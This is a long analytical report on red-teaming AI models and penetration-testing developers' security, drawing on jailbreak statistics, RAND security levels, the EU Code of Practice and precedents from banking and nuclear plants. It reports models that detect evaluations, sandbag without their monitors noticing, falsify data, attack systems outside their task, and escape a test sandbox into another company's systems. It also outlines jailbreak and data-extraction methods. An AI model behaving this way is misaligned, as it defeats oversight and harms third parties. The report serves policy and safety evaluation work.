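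In several tests since then, developing a jailbreak has still taken only hours. In 2026 the institute's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that got OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to comply with cyberattack requests, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI updated the safeguards, but the institute couldn't verify the final version because of a configuration problem. When another model refused a dangerous request, the institute's team sent it thousands of automated prompts until it complied, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

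Anthropic has protected some models with "constitutional classifiers", filters trained using written rules about what to allow and block. The British and American institutes attacked several versions of these filters on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. According to Burges Salmon, they found universal jailbreaks and other ways around the filters, and Anthropic changed the system's design in response. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Developers therefore can't assume that a filter that withstands attacks by human experts will also withstand automated ones.

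The time an attack takes also depends on who is attacking and what help they have. According to OpenAI, the institute received unreleased safeguard prototypes for its biosecurity tests and could read the reasoning of the programs that monitor the model. An equally skilled outsider would probably need longer. But once someone shares a universal jailbreak, a novice can use it in minutes.

In July 2026 FAR.AI, a research non-profit, attacked four leading models with the same automated toolkit, using several hundred thousand prompts. It estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives a cost of $58 for a jailbreak of xAI's Grok 4.5 that worked in every subject, and under $300 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found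 no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its toolkit would cost more than $14,000.

FAR.AI's result for GPT-5.6 Sol contrasts with the UK institute's findings on GPT-5.6. According to the security company Penligent's summary of OpenAI's system card, the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the specific attacks the institute reported, but the institute expected further work to uncover similar ones. FAR.AI tested after these fixes, using a toolkit that imitates a low-effort attacker. Both results can therefore be correct, but a regulator who saw only one would get a misleading picture. FAR.AI says that its result is not "a certificate of safety", and that for some models a skilled person increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold.

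Developers dispute what such rankings mean. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind told WIRED that the results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety, because not all jailbreaks are equally severe. Differences in severity could affect a comparison of the two strongest models, or the two weakest, but they are less likely to explain a gap of more than a hundredfold between models that faced the same attacks.

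### Why success rates from different tests rarely compare

Developers and journalists often compare attack success rates that may not measure the same thing. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many such comparisons are meaningless. Two rates are comparable only if both tests were designed to measure the same quantity and both measured it accurately. Differences in the number of tries, the choice of requests and the grading can each make the comparison invalid.

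One study reported a success rate of 89 per cent for a new jailbreak method and 31 per cent for an older one. The researchers took one answer to each request with the older method, but with the new one they took 392, selected the most promising and checked whether it was harmful. If a request has only a 1 per cent chance of drawing a harmful answer on each try, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98 per cent. The new method could therefore have looked far better even if each of its attempts was no more effective than an attempt with the older method.

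Chouldechova and colleagues then sent harmful requests to an older Meta model, Llama 2, without any jailbreak. They sent each request 50 times, with the randomness of the model's answers turned up. For 83 per cent of the requests, at least one answer counted as harmful. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88 per cent on that model with a similar number of tries. The two tests used different graders, so these figures aren't strictly comparable either, but much of the jailbreak's apparent success may have come from repeated tries rather than its design.

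Even a single experiment can produce more than one success rate. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran, 8,648 attacks succeeded, or 3.2 per cent of all attempts. But participants asked for a formal judgment on only 67,634 attempts, usually after seeing that an attack looked promising, and the successes are 12.8 per cent of those. Both rates are correct, so developers and critics can each quote the one that supports their case.

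OpenAI's results for Astra include a similar contrast. In the company's own tests, 0.21 per cent of indirect prompt injections succeeded. In Gray Swan's test the figure was 8.5 per cent. The number of tries explains part of the gap, since 15 independent attempts at the lower rate would succeed at least once about 3 per cent of the time. Differences in the attacks and scenarios presumably explain the rest.

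Some lists of "harmful" requests contain harmless ones, so a model can get a high attack success rate without doing anything dangerous. Chouldechova and colleagues found a request for tips on using adult dating apps in one set of 160. Of ten requests about political activities, they judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in only one case, while seven were borderline and two were plainly acceptable.

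The choice of attacks can also favour one model over another. OpenAI built its fixed jailbreak tests from attacks designed to beat its earlier models, and it notes that those models would be expected to do badly on them. In the cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra probably is stronger, but the choice of attacks may explain as much of the gap as any real difference between the models.

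Grading is a less obvious source of error. Most large tests use a program to decide whether an answer is harmful, and the program makes mistakes. The rate it reports is, on average:

reported rate = (share of real successes it catches × true rate) + (share of failures it wrongly counts × (1 − true rate))

A grader that is equally accurate on two models can still make one look much less safe than the other, even when attacks truly succeed half the time on both. For example, it might catch 76 per cent of the real successes on the first model and wrongly count 16 per cent of the failures as successes, giving a reported success rate of 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5, or 46 per cent. On the second model, it might catch 90 per cent of the successes and wrongly count 30 per cent of the failures, giving a reported rate of 60 per cent. The grader is right 80 per cent of the time on both models. Chouldechova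 and colleagues give an example with these same reported rates, and recommend that testers publish the grader's accuracy separately for each model and each type of attack.

A law that set a maximum attack success rate would therefore mean little unless it also specified the requests, the number of tries and the grading method. Specifying these would make companies' results comparable, as FAR.AI's ranking does, provided the regulator regularly replaced the attacks.

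### What a clean result is worth

Even if every attack in a test fails, the test can only put an upper limit on the success rate. Suppose that a red team makes 3,000 independent attempts on a model and none succeeds. If each attempt has a probability p of success, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^3000, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.001. The testers can therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the success rate is no higher than about 3/3,000, or 0.1 per cent.

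At a success rate of 0.1 per cent, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.999^1000). The true rate may be much lower than 0.1 per cent, or even zero, but the test can't distinguish between these possibilities. To be confident that 1,000 attempts had less than a 1 per cent chance of even one success, the red team would need to make about 300,000 attempts without a single failure of the safeguards, which is possible with an automated tool but not for a small team of biologists.

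The calculation also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that earlier attempts don't affect later ones. Neither assumption holds for inventive attackers, who study the refusals and change their approach, so their hundredth attempt may be much better than their first. When they find a universal jailbreak, the chance of success on the next request jumps from almost zero to almost 100%. They also borrow from each other. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and on models from several developers.

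Attackers also differ greatly in skill. Suppose the 3,000 attempts came from 300 testers who made ten each, and one potential attacker in 1,000 knows a technique that works half the time. The chance that none of the 300 testers knows it is 0.999^300, or about 74 per cent, so the test would probably record no successful attacks. But someone who knew the technique would almost certainly succeed within ten tries. The test result may therefore be weak evidence of safety against the rare expert who worries the public most.

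In the contest data, Dziemian and colleagues found that successes rose roughly in line with attempts for every model, as if each attempt had the same fixed chance of success. But a small number of skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results, so the average success rate was too low for these experts and too high for most others.

Success rates vary between requests as well as between attackers, and an average doesn't show this. An average of 20 per cent could mean that every harmful request works one time in five, or that a fifth of the requests always work and the rest never do. An attacker with 50 tries at each request would get nearly everything in the first case and no more than a fifth in the second.

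Only some of these departures from the assumptions help the attacker. Someone who rewords one blocked idea 1,000 times doesn't have 1,000 separate chances, and the developer may close the account long before the last attempt. The 63 per cent figure could therefore be too high for an unskilled attacker and far too low for a skilled one. A useful report of a clean test would include how many attempts the attackers made, what they knew about the defences and how they changed their methods after failing.

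### Models that notice the test

All these calculations assume that a model behaves in a test as it will after release, which is becoming less certain. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, as quoted by Vishwarupe and colleagues, found that models "distinguish between evaluation and deployment contexts and alter their behaviour accordingly". A model might behave better because it suspects a test. It might also underperform on purpose to hide an ability, which testers call sandbagging.

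Most of the recent measurements come from reading the reasoning that models write before they answer. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, spent three days with a near-final version of Astra. OpenAI's system card reports that Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it was being evaluated in 41.1 per cent of samples at one high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. Astra's rate was 50.6 per cent at the highest setting.

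In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way about its real tendencies, because Astra often recognised that it was being tested and the testing period was short.

OpenAI has tried to make its tests harder to recognise. It took more than 54,000 coding tasks that its staff had previously given to AI models, had Astra redo the last step of each, and looked for misbehaviour. Astra showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 per cent of these tasks, compared with 2.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76 per cent in the original work. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had voiced a suspicion that it was being tested, Astra still produced about 57 per cent fewer serious warnings than Sol. This suggests that Astra's better record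 isn't only due to noticing the test.

However, the method catches only suspicions that a model writes down. OpenAI also found that Astra can do harder work without written reasoning than its predecessors could. When told to underperform in tests, it could do so without the company's monitors noticing. These experiments don't show that Astra underperforms without being told to, but they do mean that a low score on a test of dangerous abilities is weaker evidence than it used to be, unless the testers have another way to bring out what the model can do.

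A model's ability to detect that it is being tested probably matters less for jailbreak tests. A criminal's request for help with a weapon looks much like a tester's, so a model that responds cautiously to one is likely to respond cautiously to the other. Filters outside the model work the same way whether or not it detects a test. The problem is greater for tests of what a model does on its own initiative, because the tester has to build an artificial situation and hope the model mistakes it for a real one.

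A model's awareness that it may be in a test can also make a failure hard to interpret. The UK institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity tasks in a simulated environment that appeared to have been given internet access by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked simulated software projects outside its task. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often reasoned that the environment might be a simulation, so the institute couldn't say how far the result would carry over to real systems. But in earlier incidents, models from other developers had wrongly stated that parts of their environment were simulated before taking actions outside their task. A developer therefore shouldn't dismiss a bad result by saying the model knew it was in a test.

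### Checking the tests against what happens later

Supporters and critics could settle much of their dispute by comparing what testers find before a release with the misuse that follows it. Before the release, the red team would record which harms the model could contribute to, which safeguards the team broke and how long that took, and where they expected the next failures. They could file this record confidentially with a regulator if necessary. The developer would then count confirmed cases of misuse in the same categories. Supporters would have strong evidence that red-teaming works if most of the serious cases involved weaknesses that testers had found or predicted, while critics would have strong evidence against it if most came by routes that nobody had thought to test.

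Researchers could check measures such as FAR.AI's in a similar way. A model that costs $58 to jailbreak should have more confirmed misuse per user than one that costs over $14,000, after adjusting for differences in what the models can do. If it doesn't, either attackers are not looking for the model that is easiest to jailbreak, or the price measures something that matters little to them.

OpenAI has partly attempted this kind of comparison. In 2026, AI agents working on one of its cybersecurity tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later tested the safeguards that protected its public products at the time and said it believed they would have prevented the incident. This is weaker evidence than a prediction, because the company already knew what the attack looked like.

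OpenAI's replay of staff coding tasks is closer to a forecast. Astra received 34 serious warnings in 54,218 tasks, against 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so OpenAI could check whether the rate of such warnings in actual work also falls by about half. OpenAI cautions that its staff use the model differently from the public, so public use would need a separate comparison.

Red-teaming results are hard to compare with later misuse for three reasons. Developers count only the misuse they detect, and they see almost nothing of what people do with published weights. Catastrophes are so rare that a year without one is little evidence about the safety of any particular model. And when good red-teaming leads a developer to repair a weakness before release, that weakness never appears in the misuse figures, which removes some of the evidence that the red-teaming was useful.

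A developer or regulator could test how well a red team finds flaws by secretly weakening several safeguards in a private copy of the model and asking the team to attack it. Knowing how many weaknesses they had planted, the organisers could calculate what share the team found, and how that share changed with more time or different testers. The planted flaws would have to resemble real ones, which is difficult when nobody knows what the undiscovered flaws look like. But if a team found only two of ten planted weaknesses, a regulator would have good reason to discount its failure to find any others.

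## What penetration tests can show about a developer's security

Success in a penetration test is easier to define than success in red-teaming a model. Testers either copy a dummy weights file or they don't, and nobody has to judge how harmful an answer is. A failed attempt is harder to interpret, because the result depends on who attacked, where they started and how long they had.

### What a thief or saboteur would want

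*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the think tank RAND, sets out the most widely used scheme for protecting model weights. The weights are the product of a developer's spending on computing power, data and research, so a thief who copies them avoids nearly all of that cost. RAND put the cost of using a stolen model at the time at less than half a cent for about 750 words. The report also describes at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its day had permanently leaked.

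Model weights can fill terabytes, so copying them out of the network takes time and gives security staff a chance to notice. Training code and research know-how are much smaller. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extend RAND's scheme to the techniques that make models better or cheaper to train. They report that between 2012 and 2023 such techniques halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language models about every eight months. A technique like this can be short enough to send in an email, or for an employee who leaves for a competitor to remember. The experts at their workshop worried most about people, including staff who say too much at conferences. A penetration test can establish whether a stolen employee account gives access to the research code, but not what researchers tell people outside the company.

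Developers also have to protect their test environments, the computers on which they try out models before release. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* acknowledges that research workloads often run without the safeguards used for the company's public products. An intruder there could find a model that is more capable and less restricted than any on sale. The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) counts AI models themselves among a company's possible insider threats, alongside disgruntled employees and industrial spies.

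### RAND's classes of attacker

RAND sorts attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", according to the people, time, money and prior advantages behind them.

| Class | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget | Advantages at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | One, with some professional knowledge | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
| OC2 | Professional hacker | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Own hacking infrastructure |
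| OC3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure; insiders have fewer resources but already have access |
| OC4 | Leading state-sponsored group | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, intercepted communications |
| OC5 | Top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

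Each class has a matching security level, from SL1 to SL5, which describes the protection a company would need against it. RAND drew up the levels using 32 interviews and a catalogue of 38 ways to steal weights, ranging from exploiting out-of-date software to bribery and armed break-ins. Extra protection against one doesn't make up for weak protection against another. Even if a company has a strong firewall, a cleaner could still copy the weights onto a USB stick, so a test confined to the network leaves much of the company's security unexamined.

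Testing becomes more demanding at each level. At SL1, the company's own staff look for flaws at least once a year. SL2 requires a penetration test by an accredited outside firm before anyone considers the system secure. At SL3, the company hires an elite outside team, pays it well, and gives it the system's design, its code and an employee's login to act as a disloyal insider. Testers also try to get into the buildings. SL4 requires testers with a record of dealing with foreign intelligence services, and a team that starts at the server holding the weights and looks for ways to get data out. At SL5, the company also searches for critical flaws that nobody else has discovered.

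From SL3 upwards, RAND also requires at least two independent layers of defence, each of which should hold even if every other layer has failed. Testers attack the layers separately, and the developer fails if any one layer fails. A developer whose access controls were defeated would therefore fail even if its monitoring then caught the testers. This is a more useful standard than whether anyone got in, since a real attacker may use a stolen password or an unknown software flaw to get past the first layer.

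The scheme is weakest at its upper levels, where the stakes are highest. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. RAND describes the levels as a rough guide, not a compliance standard, so a legislature that copied them into law would give them more authority than RAND claims for them.

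Several organisations have still built on the scheme. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 recommended RAND levels for models with particular dangerous capabilities. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a group of more than 50 people, including decision-makers from AI laboratories, who are working out how to reach it. Some of the measures, such as building new facilities, take years to plan. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme for reaching SL5.

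### How the choice of attacker decides what a pass means

The Code of Practice requires companies that sign it to set a "Security Goal" naming the attackers they intend to stop. The goal must cover insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the company expects. The Code defines the non-state outsiders as roughly equivalent to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation, with major hacking infrastructure but no existing access to the company. This is almost exactly RAND's OC3 without the insiders.

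The definition doesn't include governments. A developer has to add hostile states if it expects them to attack, and the maker of one of the world's best models would struggle to argue that it doesn't. But the Code gives no figures for a state attacker, so one developer that promises to resist "state actors" might mean a regional intelligence service working for a few weeks, while another might mean a hundred people working for a year.

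Suppose a developer commissions three tests of the same network. A lone tester works for two weeks and fails to break in. Ten specialists spend four months on it, break into a supplier and reach the dummy weights through the supplier's account. Another team starts with an ordinary researcher's login and reaches them in an afternoon. The developer could truthfully announce that an outside expert had failed to breach its defences, but a reader who didn't know about the other two tests would be badly misled. A published result should include at least the class of attacker, the starting access and the time allowed.

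Few tests give testers as much time as the attackers they imitate would have. Ten attackers working for four months put in about 170 person-weeks. The EU's detailed rules for testing banks require at least twelve weeks of active attack by at least three testers, or 36 person-weeks, about a fifth as much. Testers can make up some of the difference if the company gives them information or access that a real attacker would spend months acquiring. This is a good reason to share the design and the code with testers, as RAND insists. Without such help, a short test mainly measures how much the testers can learn in two weeks, though a developer may object that no outsider would start with it.

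As with jailbreaks, passing one test is weak evidence that a developer can withstand repeated attacks. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. A developer with a 90 per cent chance of stopping any one of them would probably pass a single realistic test, but five independent attempts would have about a 41 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9^5). A company's record of avoiding known thefts is also weak evidence of security, because sophisticated intruders often stay hidden for years.

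Penetration tests can support stronger conclusions about some defences. One of RAND's suggestions for SL3 is to let researchers run any code they like on a server that holds the weights, while limiting everything that leaves the server to, say, 400 kilobytes an hour, or about 3.5 gigabytes a year. RAND warns that a thief may not need a full copy, since compressed weights or a quarter of the model could be enough, and advises companies to assume that the useful part is at most a tenth of the stored size. For a one-terabyte model, that is still 100 gigabytes, which would take more than 28 years to extract. Testers can then focus on whether anyone can change or bypass the limit. A well-tested limit is better evidence of security than a general failure to break in, though it would lose its value if much smaller models became dangerous.

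The capabilities of each attacker class also change over time. Nevo expects AI models to give increasing help to attackers with few resources. If one hacker with a good model can do the work of ten, an operation that costs €1 million today may cost far less in a few years. A developer that passed a test against the Code's attacker would then need to test again against a stronger one with the same budget.

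### What the EU's code requires, and what it leaves open

Appendix 4.5 of the Code of Practice deals with how companies check their own defences. Signatories must "obtain assurance" that their measures meet the Security Goal, and the appendix lists the ways to do so:

- regular security reviews by independent outsiders, if the company's own expertise is inadequate
- "frequent red-teaming as appropriate", to test control of the network and the buildings and to find gaps
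- bug bounties for systems that the public can reach
- periodic integrity tests of staff

It also requires a way for outsiders to report flaws, software that detects intruders, and a security team that responds to the alerts.

This list is sensible and goes further than the American state laws by naming red-teaming of the company as well as the model. But it sets no interval and no pass mark, and "frequent" could mean monthly or every other year. The Code is more specific elsewhere. Appendix 4.3 makes companies check at least every six months which people and software may access unreleased weights. The condition on outside reviews is also weak, because the company judges whether its own expertise is adequate, and a team that lacks expertise may not realize it.

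The words "as appropriate" have some force because the Code's glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether through best practice or something better. The EU's AI Office could therefore argue that a developer of a leading model who tests once every three years is not complying, or that a company whose testers copied the dummy weights hadn't met its Security Goal. These arguments would be easier to win if the Code stated which result counts as a failure. Companies may also replace the listed measures with alternatives that achieve the same objective, so a developer could try to justify having no red team.

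Models less capable than one whose weights anybody can download are exempt from the security rules. That seems reasonable, because a thief would gain little by stealing them.

### What developers have disclosed

Developers have published far less about attacks on their networks than about attacks on their models. OpenAI announced in March 2025 that the security firm SpecterOps was running simulated attacks on its corporate, cloud and production systems. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that May, it described new protections for the model's weights, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Neither announcement included a test report showing what access the testers started with, how long they had, what they reached and whether the defenders noticed.

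Large software companies commonly let business customers read a summary of a penetration test under a confidentiality agreement, and AI developers do the same. The summary usually covers the product the customer buys. A bank that uses a chatbot, for example, wants to know whether other customers can read its conversations, but has less reason to ask about the machines the developer uses to train its next model.

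*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared companies' published practices with a draft of the Code. Such a comparison can identify companies that say nothing about testing their security, but it can't show how well the other companies carry out the testing they describe.

The AI Office should be able to learn more, because the Code requires a company to send it a report before putting a model on the market. The report must describe the company's Security Goal and its defences and explain how far they follow guidance such as RAND's. The company must also attach any available reports from independent security reviews, as far as confidentiality agreements allow, but it will have none to attach if it commissioned no outside review. The public gets at most a summary, and the company may remove anything from it that would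 weaken its security.

Keeping test results secret makes sense until the company has repaired the flaws, but a short statement such as "ten testers with staff logins failed to copy the dummy weights in three months" would help an attacker very little. Financial regulators and CISA, the US cyber defence agency, have both published findings from their tests.

### Threat-led tests of banks

The fullest precedent for compulsory penetration testing is in finance. The Bank of England launched its scheme, CBEST, in 2014, and the European Central Bank published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, made such tests a legal duty. All three use threat-led penetration tests, which are long, covert attacks on live systems, modelled on intelligence about the criminals and states that each institution faces.

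A CBEST test has four phases. In the first, the regulator and the firm agree which important services to test, such as the system that makes payments. A specialist company then studies who might attack the firm and how, and turns its findings into realistic scenarios. In the third phase, a separate team attacks, while only a handful of people inside the firm know that the intruders are testers. If the team gets stuck, these insiders may help it so that it can test the rest of the scenario. Finally, the testers and the firm's defenders go through what happened, and the firm writes a repair plan for the regulator.

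Articles 26 and 27 of DORA put a similar process into law. Regulators choose which institutions must test the live systems behind some or all of their critical functions at least every three years. Testers must have proven expertise, be certified or follow a formal code of conduct, and carry insurance that covers their negligence and misconduct. Some institutions may use their own staff, but they must hire outside testers for every third test, and the most important banks must always use outside testers. After the test, the institution sends the regulator a summary of the findings and its repair plan, and receives a document confirming that the test followed the rules.

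That document does not certify that a bank is secure. TIBER-EU states that its tests have no pass or fail, because their purpose is to reveal strengths and weaknesses. This gives banks less reason to demand an easy test, but it also means that legislators can't use TIBER-EU as a model for setting a pass mark for AI developers.

The Bank of England publishes summaries of what CBEST tests find, without naming the firms. The weaknesses are often basic ones, such as poor passwords, unpatched systems and staff who fall for a convincing phone call. Compulsory tests evidently find problems that well-funded, closely supervised institutions had missed. It is much less clear whether the tests have made banks more secure. The summaries don't track a firm from one test to the next or compare its losses before and after, and many of the same weaknesses appear year after year. That could mean that repairs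 don't last, or that different firms took part and good testers always find something. DORA is too new to show whether testing improves security.

A regulator could already copy most of this for AI developers, including the separate intelligence company, the covert attack and the repair plan. The comparison fails in three respects. Banks have suffered so many attacks that an intelligence company can describe their likely attackers in detail, but very few thefts of frontier weights are publicly known. A bank can often reverse a fraudulent payment or compensate the victim, but a developer can't retrieve copied weights, so it has more need to prevent theft than to recover from it. Anonymous summaries work for banks because there are many of them, but if a regulator published the weaknesses of "a large frontier developer", readers could narrow it down to a few companies.

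### Government attackers who publish their results

CISA has published detailed accounts of test attacks on organisations that it doesn't name. In 2022 its testers attacked a large critical infrastructure organisation at the organisation's request. CISA considered the organisation's security mature, but the staff never detected the intruders, even when the testers tried to set off a response. A second login step kept the team out of one sensitive business system. The team had a workable plan for reaching another system but ran out of time, so its failure to get in doesn't show that the system was secure.

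CISA's testers later spent months in part of a federal agency's network before its defenders knew about them. These reports are more informative than anything an AI developer has published about its own security. They describe each stage of the attack, which defences worked and what the organisation should change. A developer could publish a similar account after fixing the problems, leaving out the details of its weight storage.

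The reports are poor evidence about the effects of compulsory testing, however, because most of the organisations volunteered. Federal agencies, which have had to test their systems every year since 2002, are a better case, but their record is discouraging. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps the government's staff records, revealed that intruders had stolen background-check information on 21.5 million people. Its inspector general had been reporting serious weaknesses for years, but the duty to test had not made anyone fix them in time. The case shows that a yearly test isn't enough, but it doesn't prove that compulsory tests are useless, because nobody can tell how many other thefts they prevented.

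AI developers have newer systems than such agencies and are better able to pay for excellent security staff. But they also change their infrastructure constantly, so a careful report on last spring's network may describe machines that the company no longer uses.

### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

Since 2005, US law has required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses nuclear power plants, to hold regular mock armed attacks at each plant. A trained team with laser weapons tries to reach and disable equipment whose loss could damage the reactor, and the plant's guards try to stop it. The Commission defines the attacker in advance, in a partly secret document called the design basis threat. Unlike the bank tests, the exercise has a clear measure of failure, which is whether the attackers could have destroyed the equipment.

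Earlier versions of the exercises show that a test with a clear measure can still mislead. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2003 that plants had added guards and barriers before their exercises. A plant that passed had shown only that it could defend itself on a day it had prepared for, against mock attackers who were untrained in terrorist tactics and carried unrealistic weapons. An AI developer could similarly put extra staff on the night shift during a penetration test, which is a strong argument for keeping the date secret from the defenders.

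In 2006 the same office found that plants had made substantial improvements after the Commission required them to defend against a stronger attacker. This is probably the best evidence in any of these industries that a compulsory standard, backed by mock attacks, changed what companies did. But the Commission was tightening several rules at once after the attacks of September 2001, so the improvements can't all be attributed to the exercises. No real assault on a plant has tested whether the improvements would work.

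According to the 2006 report, the Commission's staff also removed some weapons from their proposed list after the industry objected, which made it look as if they had considered what plants could afford to resist rather than what terrorists might bring. AI developers would have the same incentive to argue for assuming a weaker attacker. They could also argue more plausibly than the plants that defending against a strong one is unrealistic, because RAND's experts disagree about whether anyone can resist a determined state.

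The comparison with AI is otherwise loose. A nuclear plant stays in one place for decades, and its guards will usually know that an attack has begun. A developer's weights may be stored in several data centres, and a thief can copy them without removing anything. The nuclear exercises are a good model for specifying the attacker and the target in advance, but they offer little guidance on detecting a covert theft.

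### When a test gets out

In July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation left their test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. According to Fortune (2026), the models were pursuing their assigned task and had no malicious aim. Testing what a model can do and testing whether a company's network is secure had been separate activities, but the incident made them a single problem.

Developers need to attack their research systems as thoroughly as their public products. In its plan of action, OpenAI promises tools that use its own models to check the security of research environments regularly, with broader searches for flaws in software, supporting services and settings. The company also intends to move towards continuous red-teaming by AI agents. It is redesigning its research systems on the assumption that any single part may fail, with separate layers of isolation around risky work.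 Outsiders will need test results to know whether the company has kept these promises. The Code of Practice already requires sandboxes, which are sealed-off environments for running models, to reduce the risk that a model escapes. Its red-teaming clause is broad enough to cover sandboxes but doesn't mention them, so an explicit duty to attack them would be useful.

The other lesson is that testing a capable model is hazardous. To measure how well a model can hack, a developer has to give it difficult targets and remove some of the safeguards that would make it refuse. The more capable the model is, the more safety depends on containment that the developer built before knowing how capable it was. Anyone who makes such evaluations compulsory is therefore ordering companies to do something dangerous, and should also require them to contain it. Critics of mandates could fairly add that an evaluation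 rushed to meet a legal deadline may be riskier than none.

Ordinary penetration tests carry a milder version of this risk. In an assessment that CISA described in 2024, its team got into a critical infrastructure organisation through a back door left behind by somebody else's earlier security test. But a company that hires human testers agrees to the risk and signs rules about what they may touch, which Hugging Face had not done.

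OpenAI's plan makes this more pressing, because a company that uses AI agents to attack its own network is deliberately running skilled attackers near systems it wants to protect. Some precautions already exist. RAND's SL4 includes a harmless program that sits beside the weights and keeps trying to contact the outside world, so that staff learn of a gap as soon as one opens. Running such a program in a test environment before each dangerous evaluation would check the containment without risking damage. Developers could also borrow from the finance rules, which include insurance for harm to outsiders and a small group with the authority to halt the test at any time. OpenAI says it is building tools to stop evaluations quickly across the whole company. A regulator could ask to test them by starting a harmless evaluation without warning the staff on duty and timing how long they take to shut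 it down.

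## Who should do the testing, and with what access

A law that requires testing has to settle who does it and what they may see. Company staff, hired outside firms, independent researchers and government bodies could each attack a developer's models and networks. They differ in what they know, whom they depend on, how well they keep secrets and who pays them.

| | Knowledge | Independence | Secrecy | Cost |
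|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company staff | Know how the company trained the model and where it keeps its records | Weak, because the company can dismiss them | Nobody new learns the secrets | Low for each test; the company pays |
| Hired outside firms | Know attack methods and often several companies' systems, but must learn this one | Moderate, because they want the next contract | Contracts bind them, but thieves can attack them too | High; usually the company pays |
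| Independent researchers | Ask questions nobody else thought of, but rarely see inside | Strong, unless they rely on the company for access or grants | Owe the company nothing unless they sign an agreement | Low for the company; researchers bear the expense and the legal risk |
| Government bodies | May hold classified knowledge about weapons and foreign spies | Strong towards the company, weaker towards politicians | Staff have security clearances, but spies target them | Taxpayers pay, or developers pay through fees |

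Company staff will do most of the testing under any law, since they can attack a model every day while it is still in training. Some outside testers, such as METR, don't fit the table neatly. METR relies on donations and has said it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, but it works inside their companies on terms the developers agree to.

Each outside tester also gives thieves another target. In a security update, METR (2026) described two attacks on its own systems. In March, attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models and used a substantial amount of its credits. In May, attackers probed its public systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an access point METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both attacks as near misses and increased its spending on security. A law that requires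 developers to admit outside testers should probably also require those testers to undergo penetration testing.

### Degrees of access

Anyone with an account can test a model by sending requests through its public interface and reading the answers. This is enough to find jailbreaks and some other serious flaws. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word for ever. After a while it stopped and began to print text it had memorised in training, including people's contact details. About $200 worth of requests produced more than 10,000 memorised passages.

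A tester using only the public interface usually can't tell whether an attack failed because the model lacked the information, its training made it refuse, or a separate filter blocked the reply. Many developers keep a "helpful-only" version of a model, trained to be useful but not to refuse, and testers can use it to find out what information the model can provide. They can then add the safeguards back one at a time to see which one stops the attack.

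Testers learn more if they can read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. The reasoning may show that the model suspected a test, or planned something it left out of its reply. Testers can learn more still if they can read and change the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. Anthropic's researchers used this access, which customers did not have, when they tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. They suppressed activation patterns associated with suspecting a test, and the model misbehaved somewhat more often.

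Testers with access to the weights can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a small set of examples. Refusal training tends to hide dangerous knowledge without removing it, and a short fine-tuning run can bring it back. Fine-tuning can also expose a model that underperforms on purpose, because training it on correct answers to a few tasks may restore its performance on the rest. A thief could fine-tune stolen weights too, so this test gives the best indication of what a thief could get the model to do.

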